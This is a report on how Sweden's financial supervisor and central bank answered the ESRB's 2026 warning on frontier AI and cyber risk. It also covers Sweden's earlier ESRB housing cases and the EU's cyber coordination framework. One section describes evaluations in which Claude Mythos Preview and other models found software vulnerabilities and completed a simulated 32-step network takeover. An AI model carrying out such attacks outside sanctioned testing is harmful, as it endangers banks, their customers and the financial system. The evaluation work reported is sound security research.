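# How Sweden's Finansinspektionen and Riksbank responded to the ESRB's 2026 warning on frontier AI and cyber risk

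## The authorities involved and what an ESRB warning can require

On 25 June 2026 the General Board of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, adopted its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). The warning concerns advanced AI models that can find flaws in widely used software and attack through them. The ESRB considers this a danger to the financial system, not only to the firm under attack. It published the warning on 7 July, and the text appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 16 July. Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen (FI), and its central bank, the Riksbank, responded on 7 July. In a joint statement, FI's *ESRB warns of vulnerabilities in the financial system*, they called on Swedish financial institutions to prioritise "identifying,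 managing and mitigating these risks".

The warning has three easily confused dates: 25 June in its official title, 7 July when the text became public, and 16 July in a legal citation. On 2 July, the ESRB published a summary of the June meeting, *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026), which reported that cyber risk had become severe but did not mention that the Board had adopted a warning on the subject.

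### Four terms and two kinds of supervision

If a pharmacy's back door has a bad lock that anyone can open by sliding a thin strip of plastic into the gap, the flaw in the lock is a vulnerability. The strip, together with the knack of using it, is an exploit; the ESRB's definition covers any "tool, technique or method" for taking advantage of a vulnerability. The patch is the replacement part the manufacturer sends out, which gives no protection until someone has fitted it and checked that the staff can still get in. Operational resilience is the pharmacy's ability to hand out prescriptions the morning after a burglary, perhaps from stock kept at another address.

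With software, the flaw is in a program and the patch is an update, but the order of events is the same. The ESRB refers to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU regulation that sets binding rules on technology risk for financial firms, for the definitions of "vulnerability" and "operational resilience".

Financial authorities divide their work into microprudential and macroprudential policy. As the Riksbank explains the terms, the first focuses on the health of individual firms, and the second deals with finding, analysing and counteracting risks in the financial system as a whole. Checking firms one at a time can miss a weakness they share. If every pharmacy in a country had the same bad lock, for example, an inspector might find each one decently run and still miss that one trick could close them all on the same night.

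### The ESRB and its General Board

The ESRB's work is macroprudential, meaning that it deals with systemic risk. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) created the body, with its seat in Frankfurt and the President of the European Central Bank (ECB) as its chair. The regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy and the EU's internal market. Under Article 3, the ESRB collects information, ranks risks, issues warnings and recommendations, and monitors the follow-up. The regulation gives it no power to license, inspect or fine banks.

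The General Board makes the ESRB's decisions and meets at least four times a year. Article 6 provides for 37 votes, one for each of the 27 member states and ten for other members. Those ten are the ECB's President and Vice-President, a representative of the European Commission, the chairs of the three European Supervisory Authorities (for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets), and four people who lead the ESRB's scientific and technical advisory committees. According to the ESRB's *General Board*, those who attend without voting include a second representative from each member state, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, the chair of the Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, and the central bank governors of Norway and Iceland.

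In the membership list that the ESRB updated in October 2025, Sweden was the only EU country whose vote did not belong to the head of its central bank. FI's Director General held the vote, and the Riksbank's Governor, Erik Thedéen, sat on the Board without one. FI describes the same arrangement in *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)*. Johan Almenberg was FI's Director General when the warning came out. The ESRB's founding regulation gave each country's vote to its central bank governor, but a 2019 amendment allows a member state to nominate another authority instead, if that authority has the leading role in financial stability and the central bank is not the country's designated authority under EU banking law.

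FI therefore belongs to the body that issued the warning and is also one of the supervisors whose work the warning is meant to influence. Its membership doesn't make the warning a Swedish position, because under Article 7 Board members must act solely in the interest of the Union as a whole and may not take instructions from any government. Outsiders can't check how FI voted, because the Board's proceedings are confidential and any account it publishes must not make individual members identifiable.

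### What FI and the Riksbank can do at home

Within Sweden, FI has most of the powers that matter to a bank or an insurer. Firms need its permit to offer financial services. FI examines their risks and control systems, checks that they follow the law, and issues its own regulations, according to Finansinspektionen's *What we do*. Its board of directors decides on new regulations and sanctions, according to Finansinspektionen's *Board of Directors*. FI also supervises occupational pension companies and insurance intermediaries, as the insurers' industry association, Svensk Försäkring, notes in *Supervision*. FI has both macroprudential and microprudential tasks, which is why Sweden could give it the country's vote at the ESRB.

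The Riksbank analyses risks to the financial system and publishes its assessments. It also monitors the financial infrastructure (the shared systems on which payments and securities trades depend) and stands ready to lend if a crisis leaves the system short of cash. It runs RIX, the central system through which banks pay one another. Under the Riksbank Act, Svensk författningssamling's *SFS 2022:1568* (2022), it is an authority under parliament and may engage only in activities that have a basis in Swedish or EU law. It does not supervise banks and insurers in general.

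The Riksbank does have some rule-making power. *Payments Report 2022* (2022) says that act made the Riksbank responsible for ensuring that the public can pay during peacetime crises and heightened alert. The Riksbank may issue regulations defining which companies are particularly important for payments, and those companies must then plan for such situations. This power overlaps with the ESRB's concern, since a large cyberattack could be one such crisis, but it covers only payments, and only the companies the Riksbank has identified.

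The two authorities also meet in the Financial Stability Council, together with the government and the Swedish National Debt Office, which would take over a failing bank. The Council normally meets twice a year under the Minister for Financial Markets. According to the Riksbank's *Financial Stability Council*, each participant decides independently on measures in its own field, so a joint call from FI and the Riksbank gives them no joint power. If a bank ignored the call of 7 July, any supervisory consequence would have to come from FI and be based on existing law.

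### How a warning differs from a recommendation

The ESRB issues a warning when it deems a systemic risk significant. It can go further and issue a recommendation, which sets out remedial action. Regulation 1092/2010 treats the two differently at almost every stage.

| | Warning | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Votes to adopt | Simple majority of the voting members present | Two-thirds of the votes cast |
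| Votes to publish | Two-thirds of the votes cast | Two-thirds of the votes cast |
| Timeline for a response | Not required | Required |
| Duty of the addressee to report back | None | Must report its actions and justify any inaction |
| Follow-up by the ESRB | Monitoring | Monitoring, and a possible finding of non-compliance |

The duty to report back is the most important of these differences. Under Article 17, an authority that receives a recommendation must tell the European Parliament, the Council (where the member states' governments sit), the Commission and the ESRB what it has done and "substantiate any inaction", a mechanism usually called "comply or explain". If the ESRB decides that the addressee has neither followed the recommendation nor given an adequate reason, it informs the addressee, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant European Supervisory Authorities. If the recommendation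 was public, the Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present that finding, and the addressee may ask to take part in the discussion. Article 17 provides for nothing harsher, so even a recommendation relies on embarrassment and argument, and an authority may decline to act if it has a good reason.

Article 17 applies only to recommendations, so a supervisor that ignored the June warning and never reported to the ESRB would breach no reporting duty under that article. However, Article 3 makes monitoring the follow-up to warnings one of the ESRB's tasks, and Article 15 obliges national supervisors and central banks to give the ESRB the information it needs for its tasks. The ESRB can therefore ask FI what it has done about frontier AI, but FI doesn't have to volunteer an account or defend its choices.

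The 2026 document is legally a warning, although much of it reads like a recommendation. It says supervisors "should give appropriate priority" to work on cyber risk, and that authorities "should" do several other things. In the opening lines, the General Board relies on Article 3(2)(c), which covers warnings, and on Articles 16 and 18. It does not cite Article 3(2)(d), which covers recommendations, or Article 17. The text appeared in the C series of the Official Journal, which is for notices and information; EU legislation goes in the L series.

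Under Article 16, the ESRB can address a warning or recommendation to the Union, member states, the European Supervisory Authorities, national supervisors and macroprudential authorities, the ECB in its role as a bank supervisor, and the authorities that deal with failing banks. It can also address a recommendation to the Commission if it concerns EU legislation. The list begins with "in particular", so it is not strictly closed, but it names only public bodies, not banks, insurers or AI companies. A warning reaches those companies through an authority that has power over them. In Sweden, the practical purpose of the joint statement was to relay the warning in this way.

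The General Board may also issue a general warning, as it did in June 2026. The warning lists no addressees, but FI and the Riksbank described it in their statement as a formal warning "to the EU". That is a fair reading, since the text is meant for authorities across the Union. The distinction matters little, because Article 17 doesn't require recipients of a warning to reply.

Publishing a warning requires a separate decision by the Board, with two-thirds of the votes cast in favour rather than the simple majority needed for adoption. At least two-thirds of the members entitled to vote must be present, and the Board cannot use the lower quorum otherwise available at extraordinary meetings. Before deciding, it must inform the Council early enough for the Council to react. It must then tell the addressees before the warning is published, and they have the right to publish their own views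 in response. These extra requirements make sense because a public statement that the financial system is in danger can itself unsettle markets. The vote count for the 2026 warning is secret, but at least two-thirds of the votes cast must have supported publication.

### Sweden outside the banking union

The ECB set the only firm deadline in the warning, 31 October 2026. As an example of what authorities were already doing, the ESRB cited a letter in which the ECB asked the largest banks it supervises for an action plan by that date. The ECB published the letter on the same day as the warning, and the ESRB welcomed it in its press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The deadline did not apply to banks based in Sweden, because the ECB does not supervise them.

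The reason is the banking union, under which the ECB directly supervises the most significant banks of the participating countries. Euro area countries must take part. Other EU members may choose to, as the Martens Centre's *Bulgaria's Adoption of the Euro* (2026) explains, and Bulgaria and Croatia did so in 2020, before they adopted the euro. A country outside the euro area joins by requesting what ECB Banking Supervision's *Close cooperation with the ECB* calls "close cooperation" between the ECB and its national supervisor. Sweden has kept its own currency and has not joined. The ECB's *Market Infrastructure Board* (2026), a membership list from June 2026, still lists the Riksbank among the central banks from outside the euro area.

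Sweden considered joining the banking union, but its two authorities disagreed. The Riksbank's 2020 *Consultation response regarding Sweden and the banking union* noted that the ECB directly supervises at least the three most significant credit institutions in each participating country. FI would have had a vote on the board that prepares the ECB's supervisory decisions, but the Governor of the Riksbank would have had no seat on the ECB's Governing Council, which can object to those decisions. The Riksbank still favoured membership because Swedish banks do so much business across borders. FI opposed it. According to a news agency report carried by WHBL, FI argued that Sweden could not take part on equal terms and that its position outside the euro area could matter most in a critical situation. Erik Thedéen, who headed FI at the time, welcomed the ESRB's warning six years later as Governor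 of the Riksbank.

So a bank based in Sweden answers to FI, and FI had to decide for itself whether to set anything like the ECB's October deadline. Banking groups that operate in several countries can fall under both supervisors. SEB and Swedbank, two of Sweden's largest banks, own subsidiaries in the Baltic states, and the Riksbank pointed out in the same consultation that the ECB already supervised those subsidiaries directly. Some foreign groups also have branches in Sweden. Of the five banks that the Riksbank counted as major in early 2026, three have their headquarters in Stockholm and two are branches of foreign groups, one Finnish and one Danish, according to *List of banks in Sweden*. A branch is not a separate company, and the authority that supervises the parent bank is mainly responsible for supervising the branch, which for the Finnish group means the ECB.

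FI conveyed the ESRB's concern to all other firms in the Swedish market, including the Stockholm banks, insurers and pension companies. The ECB does not supervise insurers or pension companies in any country. Finansinspektionen (2026) listed the joint statement of 7 July on its news page under the labels ESRB and DORA, of which only DORA refers to rules that financial firms must follow.

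## What Sweden did after earlier ESRB warnings, 2016 to 2022

The ESRB issued Sweden a warning about its housing market in 2016 and a recommendation on the same subject in 2019. The Swedish authorities agreed with the ESRB both times, and they tightened mortgage rules after the 2016 warning. Sweden had started restricting mortgages years earlier, however, so the ESRB may not have caused the tightening. In September 2022 the ESRB issued a general warning for the whole EU.

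### The 2016 warning on housing

The ESRB's General Board adopted the first warning, *Sårbarheter på medellång sikt inom sektorn bostadsfastigheter i Sverige* (2016), on 22 September 2016. The ESRB published it on 28 November with warnings to seven other countries, each addressed to the relevant ministers, according to its *European Systemic Risk Board Issues Eight Warnings on Medium-Term Residential Real Estate* (2016). Swedish house prices had risen faster than incomes, and estimates from the ECB and the International Monetary Fund suggested that homes were overvalued. Households that took out a new mortgage in 2015 owed on average four times their yearly disposable income, and some owed seven times.

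The ESRB was concerned that if unemployment rose or house prices fell, some borrowers would default and the banks would lose money on their mortgages. Other borrowers would keep up their payments by cutting other spending, which would deepen the downturn. Swedish banks also relied heavily on market funding and foreign currency, and their close ties with other Nordic and Baltic banks could spread the trouble abroad. But the ESRB acknowledged that Swedish banks were profitable and well capitalised, and that stress tests suggested they could cope with a severe downturn.

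The finance ministry's reply on behalf of the government (Finansdepartementet, 2016) is dated 21 November, a week before the warning became public. The government agreed that house prices and household debt were "causes for concern" and listed the steps Sweden had already taken. It promised no new limit on lending, and considered it too early to judge the effect of the latest step, a mortgage repayment rule introduced only months before. In the Riksbank's *The ESRB warns Sweden re vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sector*, Stefan Ingves, then Governor, called the warning "well in line with the Riksbank's view" and repeated the bank's call for measures in several policy areas.

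The table combines the measures in the government's reply with those the ESRB recorded three years later in the recitals to its *Medium-term vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sector in Sweden* (2019).

| Year | Measure | Before or after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A cap on new mortgages at 85% of the home's value | Before |
| By 2016 | A floor of 25% on the risk weights for mortgages | Before |
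| 2016 | Yearly repayment of 2% on new loans above 70% of the home's value, and 1% on those between 50% and 70% | Before |
| 2017 | One extra percentage point of yearly repayment on new loans above 4.5 times the borrower's income | After |
| 2018 | The same 25% risk-weight floor, now under Article 458 of the EU's capital rules | After |
| 2018 | An increase in the countercyclical capital buffer from 2% to 2.5%, effective September 2019 | After |

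The repayment rules, usually called amortisation requirements, set how much a borrower must repay each year. Suppose a household earns SEK 600,000 a year and borrows SEK 3 million to buy a home worth SEK 4 million. The loan is 75% of the home's value, so under the 2016 rule the household must repay 2% a year, or SEK 60,000. Because the loan is also five times the household's income, the 2017 rule raises the rate to 3%, or SEK 90,000 a year. Some buyers will decide to borrow less as a result.

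The risk-weight floor applies to banks, which must hold capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) in proportion to their risk-weighted loans. Large banks calculate the weights with their own models, which can assign very low weights to mortgages. At a weight of 5%, SEK 1 billion of mortgages would count as SEK 50 million, and a capital requirement of, say, 15% would come to SEK 7.5 million. With a floor of 25%, the same mortgages would count as SEK 250 million and the bank would need SEK 37.5 million. The countercyclical buffer is extra capital that banks build up in good times and that FI can release in a crisis.

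Of the three later measures, the risk-weight floor is the weakest evidence that the warning had an effect. The floor was already 25% when the government replied to the ESRB, and FI's 2018 decision kept it at that level and changed its legal basis. The 2017 amortisation rule is stronger evidence, because it was new and dealt with debt relative to income, which the ESRB had singled out. But FI had been working on that problem independently. *The role of macroprudential policy*, an undated paper by the Swedish banks' association, Finance Sweden, mentions only one amortisation requirement and reports that FI had put forward a possible limit on household debt of 600% of income. The government was also proposing to widen FI's mandate at the time. The ESRB probably strengthened FI's position in a debate that was already under way in Sweden.

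### The 2019 recommendation

On 27 June 2019 the ESRB followed its warning with a recommendation, which obliged Sweden to report back. House prices had stopped rising and stood at about their 2016 level, but the ESRB still considered them too high, and household debt had increased significantly. The ESRB judged Sweden's measures appropriate but only "partially sufficient". Part of the problem lay outside financial regulation, in a housing shortage and in tax relief on mortgage interest, which encourages borrowing.

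In the first part of the recommendation, the ESRB asked Sweden to review the policies behind these structural causes and to report by 31 October 2022. In the second part, it asked the Swedish authorities to monitor whether new borrowers could withstand a downturn, and to tighten lending or capital rules if the results got worse. Reports on that work were due every October from 2020 to 2022.

Ingves and Erik Thedéen, then head of FI, replied jointly in Finansinspektionen's *ESRB recommendation to Sweden for vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sector* (2019). They welcomed the recommendation, especially its emphasis on structural causes. Neither FI nor the Riksbank sets taxes or building rules, so the ESRB was backing them on a matter that only the government and parliament could settle.

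The outcome was modest. The ESRB's next assessment, relayed in February 2022 by the economics blog The Unassuming Economist (2022), still rated Sweden's housing vulnerabilities as high. Of the eleven countries that had received a warning or recommendation in 2019, six now had a medium rating. According to Central Banking's *Riksbank calls for housing and tax reforms to reduce financial risks*, the Riksbank was still asking for reform in a later stability report. It argued that the lack of reforms had helped make FI's mortgage measures necessary, and it praised FI for taking them. On housing, then, FI and the Riksbank agreed with the ESRB and with each other, but disagreed with the politicians responsible for housing and tax policy.

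### The general warning of September 2022

On 22 September 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices, the General Board adopted the ESRB's first general warning, *Vulnerabilities in the Union financial system* (2022). It concerned supervisors across the Union and did not single out any country. The ESRB named three severe risks: companies and households struggling to pay their debts, a sharp fall in asset prices, and weaker loans and profits at banks. It also listed cyber risk, in the lower "elevated" category, because the war had made large-scale cyber incidents more likely. The ESRB called on authorities to preserve or build up banks' capital buffers.

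A week later, the Riksbank relayed the warning in a short notice, *ESRB warns about vulnerabilities in the EU financial system* (2022), which announced no Swedish measure. Reuters' *Swedish central bank calls on banks to restrict dividends as risks rise* (2022) reported that on 9 November the Riksbank asked banks to hold back on large dividends and share buybacks. The request was consistent with the ESRB's call for resilience, but the Riksbank made it for domestic reasons, chiefly the banks' lending to highly indebted commercial property companies.

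FI probably decided to raise Sweden's countercyclical buffer to 2% before the ESRB's warning called for larger buffers. The 2% rate has applied since 22 June 2023, nine months after the warning, but authorities normally announce an increase about a year before it takes effect, so that banks have time to raise the capital. That would put FI's decision in the summer of 2022. FI was also rebuilding a buffer that it had cut to zero at the start of the pandemic. The ESRB itself noted that some national authorities had already tightened their policies. Finansinspektionen (2026) records that FI left the rate unchanged in December 2025.

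### From cyber reports to a coordination framework

The ESRB had been studying cyber risk separately. In February 2020 it published *Systemic cyber risk*, a report on how an incident at one firm could become a crisis for the financial system. The ESRB's *A pan-European systemic cyber incident coordination framework for relevant authorities* (2022) summarises how this can happen. An incident first disrupts an important service. The disruption can then spread because other firms depend on that service, because financial losses pass from firm to firm, or because people lose confidence in the system.

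The second of these documents is a recommendation, ESRB/2021/17. The General Board adopted it on 2 December 2021, and the ESRB published it on 27 January 2022, according to a note by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, *Recommendation of the ESRB on a pan-European systemic cyber incident coordination framework* (2022). A report titled *Mitigating systemic cyber risk* accompanied it. In both, the ESRB concentrated on the danger that authorities would hinder one another during an attack. For instance, security experts might want to disconnect a bank at once to contain the damage, while financial authorities might want to keep it online until the day's payments were complete. If each acted alone, their decisions could conflict and frighten the public further.

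The ESRB asked the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) to prepare a common framework with the ECB, the ESRB and national authorities. It also asked each member state to name a contact point. This was a much smaller request to Sweden than the housing recommendation because it involved no limit on what banks could do.

The ESAs announced the framework, EU-SCICF, on 17 July 2024 in the EBA's *ESAs establish framework to strengthen coordination in case of systemic cyber incidents* (2024). The ESA Joint Committee's *Terms of Reference (ToR)* (2024) for the framework's standing forum took effect on 17 January 2025, more than three years after the recommendation. Their legal basis is Article 49 of DORA.

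In normal times, the forum writes crisis procedures, agrees on common terms and runs exercises. Its members include the ESAs, the ECB, the ESRB, the European Commission, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the national authorities. The chair seeks consensus and refers disputes to the ESAs' Joint Committee. Members must keep the information they receive confidential.

The crisis mode is for major cross-border incidents or threats that could affect the EU's financial sector as a whole, so an outage at one Swedish bank would not normally qualify. According to the ESAs' factsheet, *The Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework* (2024), members in crisis mode alert one another, share information, discuss the likely impact and the tools available, and look for ways to act together. Each authority still uses its own legal powers. In the announcement carried by Finextra as *ESAs establish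 framework to strengthen coordination in case of systemic cyber incidents*, the ESAs also cautioned that further development of the framework would depend on resources and on the Commission.

### Sweden's part in the framework

Finansinspektionen (FI) disclosed that it is Sweden's contact point in its consultation reply of 6 October 2025, *Utkast till lagrådsremiss En ny funktion för operativ krishantering i den finansiella* (2025). In the same reply, FI objected to parts of a plan for a Swedish crisis function.

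The plan dated from January 2024. *En ny funktion för krishantering vid allvarliga driftstörningar i den finansiella sektorn* (Sandstedt and Verständig, 2024), a memorandum for the government, proposed a crisis function inside the Riksbank, with FI, the National Debt Office and important financial firms taking part. During a serious outage, the function would share information, coordinate the participants and propose support for firms in trouble. The Riksbank could order a firm to join, on penalty of a fine. The memorandum proposed starting on 1 January 2025, but the government was still consulting on a draft bill that October.

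FI supported most of the draft but objected to letting the Riksbank invite firms from the entire financial sector, because this would overlap with FI's role in EU-SCICF and could burden firms with demands from two authorities. FI wanted the government to consider limiting the invitations, or at least to require the Riksbank to consult FI first. It also asked for a clearer division between its own role at EU level and the Riksbank's role in Sweden, which was still unsettled even though the ESRB had warned of authorities acting at cross purposes.

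Sweden had also started its own work on cyber risk. In March 2021, FI published a long memorandum, *Cyber threats and financial stability*. On 31 March 2022, two months after the ESRB published its recommendation, the government commissioned FI to propose ways of making the sector more resilient. TechSverige, the Swedish technology industry's association, linked the commission to the deteriorating security situation in its article *Cyber threats in the financial sector to be met at express speed* (2022). In *Increased cyber security in the finance sector is needed*, FI responded that the sector "must quickly become better at preventing and handling cyber threats".

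### Why cyber risk has no equivalent of a lending limit

FI's 2021 memorandum explains why cyber risk is harder to manage than mortgage lending, where FI can change a percentage and then watch what happens to household debt. Housing debt builds up over years, which leaves time to raise a buffer, but a cyber incident can occur without warning and affect most of the sector at once. By then it may be too late for the traditional tools. FI also had poor data in 2021, with no long record of major incidents and no established definitions, and firms were often unwilling to tell competitors about their problems.

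Experts disagreed about how large the danger was. Finansinspektionen (FI) cited a Bank of England study which concluded that private attackers were unlikely to cause a systemic crisis on their own, and noted that others were more pessimistic. No known attack had yet threatened the financial system. FI still saw a reason to intervene, because a firm deciding how much to spend on security may not consider the harm an attack on it could do to everyone else.

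The capital banks hold against operational losses can pay for the damage after an attack, but it can't restore a corrupted database or restart a payment system. In a later report on policy tools, summarised in Finadium's *ESRB proposes operational policy tools for pan-European cyber resilience*, the ESRB turned to better information sharing, common crisis procedures and backup arrangements. The Riksbank staff memo *Cyberrisker och finansiell stabilitet* likewise calls for good security at each firm and attention to the system as a whole.

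It is difficult to say how much of this is enough. In *Att utveckla och implementera cybersäkerhetspolicy*, Ulrik Franke, a former guest researcher at FI, reports finding no agreement on the extent of the problem, the most effective countermeasures or the division of responsibilities. The ESRB could call Sweden's mortgage rules "partially sufficient" because it had house prices and debt ratios to compare them with. To make a similar judgement about cyber risk, FI has to examine each firm's defences, suppliers and recovery plans, and how they would hold up if many firms were attacked at once.

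## How AI-enabled cyberattacks became a supervisory concern in Sweden, 2024 to June 2026

FI first surveyed the financial sector broadly about AI in September 2024. It asked how firms used AI, but not how attackers might use it against them. By the end of May 2026, the Riksbank was naming a particular AI model as a reason for banks to strengthen their defences. FI had identified AI-assisted attacks as a present risk before that model appeared, but had not treated them as urgent.

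### What firms told FI in 2024

Finansinspektionen's Innovation Center, which follows new technology in finance, sent a questionnaire on AI to 278 selected banks, insurers, payment companies, fund managers and other firms, and received answers covering 234 of them. Finansinspektionen's *AI in the Swedish financial sector* (2024), published on 6 December, reported that 84% of firms said their employees used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Only 32% had rules for how employees could use it.

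Fewer firms had built AI into their own IT systems. Some 22% had such systems in production or development, 46% were running or planning pilot projects, and 32% had no plans for the coming year. Of the 22%, only 41% had a formally approved AI policy. The headline of FI's press notice, *AI increasingly common in the financial sector*, continued "but risk management is lagging behind". Marie Jesperson, head of the Innovation Center, said firms needed the "competence to understand and manage the risks".

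She mostly meant the risks of using AI badly. Firms that used or were testing AI most often named data quality (63%) and data protection (54%) as main concerns. A third named cybersecurity, and only 2% named concentration risk, the danger that many firms depend on the same system. The ESRB warned of a similar danger about 18 months later.

Few firms seem to have been using AI for defence either. Of the 83 AI systems they described to FI in detail, twelve helped to detect fraud and one was for cybersecurity. The true numbers were probably higher, since each firm could describe at most three in detail and FI received only summary information about another 184.

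### Outside attackers as the nearer risk

A year later, FI turned to the danger from AI used outside financial firms. Finansinspektionen's *Stability in the Financial System* (2025), published on 26 November, distinguished between the AI that financial firms use and the AI that everyone else uses. Firms' own AI might one day cause trouble if, for example, many of them bought the same trading model and all sold the same assets at once. FI called such vulnerabilities "largely hypothetical so far", because firms were mainly using AI to handle information and run chatbots.

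FI saw outside attackers as the more immediate problem. AI was already making cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation campaigns against financial firms more sophisticated, and FI wrote that this called for greater preparedness. It also explained that the problem could become systemic, because better attacks, combined with firms' reliance on the same few suppliers, could hit several important firms at once. FI expected DORA to reduce some of this risk. It added that AI might advance faster and be more disruptive than firms' use of it so far suggested.

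Finansinspektionen (FI) did not make AI-enabled attacks a separate supervisory priority for 2026. Its list of priorities, *FI:s prioriteringar i tillsynen 2026* (2026), published on 5 February, mentions AI only as a tool that FI itself would use to find patterns of financial crime. The list does include general technology risk, and FI planned to analyse the data that firms report under DORA to identify risks and check compliance. AI-enabled attacks would fall under that heading, so FI had not necessarily forgotten its November analysis, but in February it still treated them as part of ordinary technology supervision. It also kept the option of moving staff to deal with unexpected events.

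### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

One such event came two months later, on 7 April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance, and in many cases also worked out how to exploit them.

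Anthropic gave access to its Mythos model to eleven partners, mostly large technology companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to repair their products before other developers produced similar models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) described the arrangement the next day as a chance for software makers to test the model against their own defences. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the eleven partners.

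Swedish banks could still benefit, because they run much of the same software and would receive the patches, but they would also have more of them to test and install. No one could say how long the head start would last, though Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting its model as powerful, so independent tests mattered. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full takeover takes 32 steps, starting with exploring the network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. The model must carry out these steps across several computers, whereas earlier tests often measured one skill at a time.

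The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

On 13 May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. GPT-5.5, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. Within about five weeks of Anthropic's announcement, at least two companies had models that could carry out this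 attack, so restricting one of them could only delay the spread of the capability.

The ESRB used the same test as evidence for its warning. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a note published in July, reported that models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the test on average, while the newest could complete every step. The first figure is an average, equal to about 11 of the 32 steps, but the second reflects only the newest models' successful attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, so average performance still doubled within months.

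The test is much weaker evidence of how a model would perform against a defended bank. The simulated attacker starts with access to the network, so the test does not show whether a model could get in. The network has no security staff watching for intruders and lacks many of the tools that would normally detect or stop them. The model also faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

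The test may also understate what an attacker could do. The institute limited how much computing each attempt could use, and the models were still improving when they reached that limit. An attacker with more money could run a model for longer, or have people help it when it got stuck. The 20 hours is an estimate of how long a person would need, and the institute did not report timing anyone on the full attack.

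For supervisors, the rate of improvement perhaps mattered more than any single score. The AI Security Institute also tests models on shorter cybersecurity tasks, each rated by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks that the best models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded that trend. The institute cautioned that it had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and that two models were too few to establish a new trend. Still, banks often plan large system changes over several years, and at either rate the task length would double several times before such a change was finished.

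### The government's answer in April

The new model soon came up in Swedish politics. Annika Strandhäll, a Social Democratic MP, asked what the government would do about new AI-related risks to financial stability, and how far it was discussing them with banks, FI and international bodies. Niklas Wykman, the Minister for Financial Markets, replied on 22 April in Finansdepartementet's *Avancerad AI och risker för det finansiella systemet* (2026). He pointed to DORA, to a new Swedish cybersecurity law that had applied since 15 January, and to the EU's AI Act, which sets special requirements for general-purpose models that could pose a systemic risk. He did not mention Mythos or describe any talks with the banks.

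Wykman also announced that the government was proposing to raise FI's funding by SEK 6 million in 2026 as part of its spring budget. The increase was for new duties under the AI Act, not for defence against cyberattacks. The government wanted FI to act as the market surveillance authority for the financial sector, which means checking that the AI systems firms use comply with the act. Those checks matter most for systems the act classes as high-risk, such as AI that a bank uses to judge whether a person can repay a loan.

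FI had supported this plan on 23 February, in its *Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), well before Anthropic's announcement. The government's *Vårändringsbudget för 2026* (2026) is dated 9 April, two days after the announcement. The government also formalised FI's role in a decision, *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen*, which names FI as one of five authorities responsible for the AI Act in Sweden. The money may have helped FI build general expertise in AI, but it was not a response to Mythos.

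Wykman also mentioned a more relevant task. In its instructions to FI for 2026, the government had told it to strengthen the sector's resistance to hybrid threats, which are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation. FI was to collect public information about threats to the sector and pass it on to the firms that provide essential services.

### FI and the Riksbank in May

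FI returned to the subject on 20 May in *Financial stability and preparedness* (2026). It judged the Swedish financial system stable, but wrote that rapid progress in AI was making operational risks more important and could make risks in the sector harder to assess. FI had treated AI as a special topic in November, but now raised it in the opening paragraph of its overall assessment, alongside the geopolitical situation.

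The same report described FI's preparations for crisis and war. FI had published planning guidance for firms, set up a new structure for cooperation between authorities and companies, identified the firms that matter most to Sweden's total defence, and taken part in exercises. None of this was specific to AI, but much of it would be useful in any large cyberattack.

The Riksbank was more direct in its *Financial Stability Report 2026:1* (2026), presented on 29 May, which named Mythos and described how such models can shift the balance between attackers and defenders. The Riksbank called on financial institutions to assess future risks and to act early and flexibly. It said that institutions that had not yet adapted their cybersecurity to AI needed to "rapidly increase their capacity and resources in this area". Before the ESRB adopted its warning, the Riksbank had thus already asked for much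 of what it and FI would jointly request in July.

The Riksbank supported the point with a figure from METR, a US research organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete. It noted that the capability of AI models had doubled about every seven months on average over the past six years, and that the pace had increased. The AI Security Institute put METR's doubling time since late 2024 at about four months.

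The Riksbank was more worried that spring about the war in the Middle East than about cyber risk. The slides for its press conference, the Riksbank's *The war in the Middle East increases uncertainty* (2026), put the war first, and most of the report deals with interest rates, debt and property companies. The war was partly a cyber risk too, because it had made US technology companies targets of physical and digital attacks. Swedish banks depend on some of those companies, so an attack on one could disrupt services in Sweden even if Sweden was not the target.

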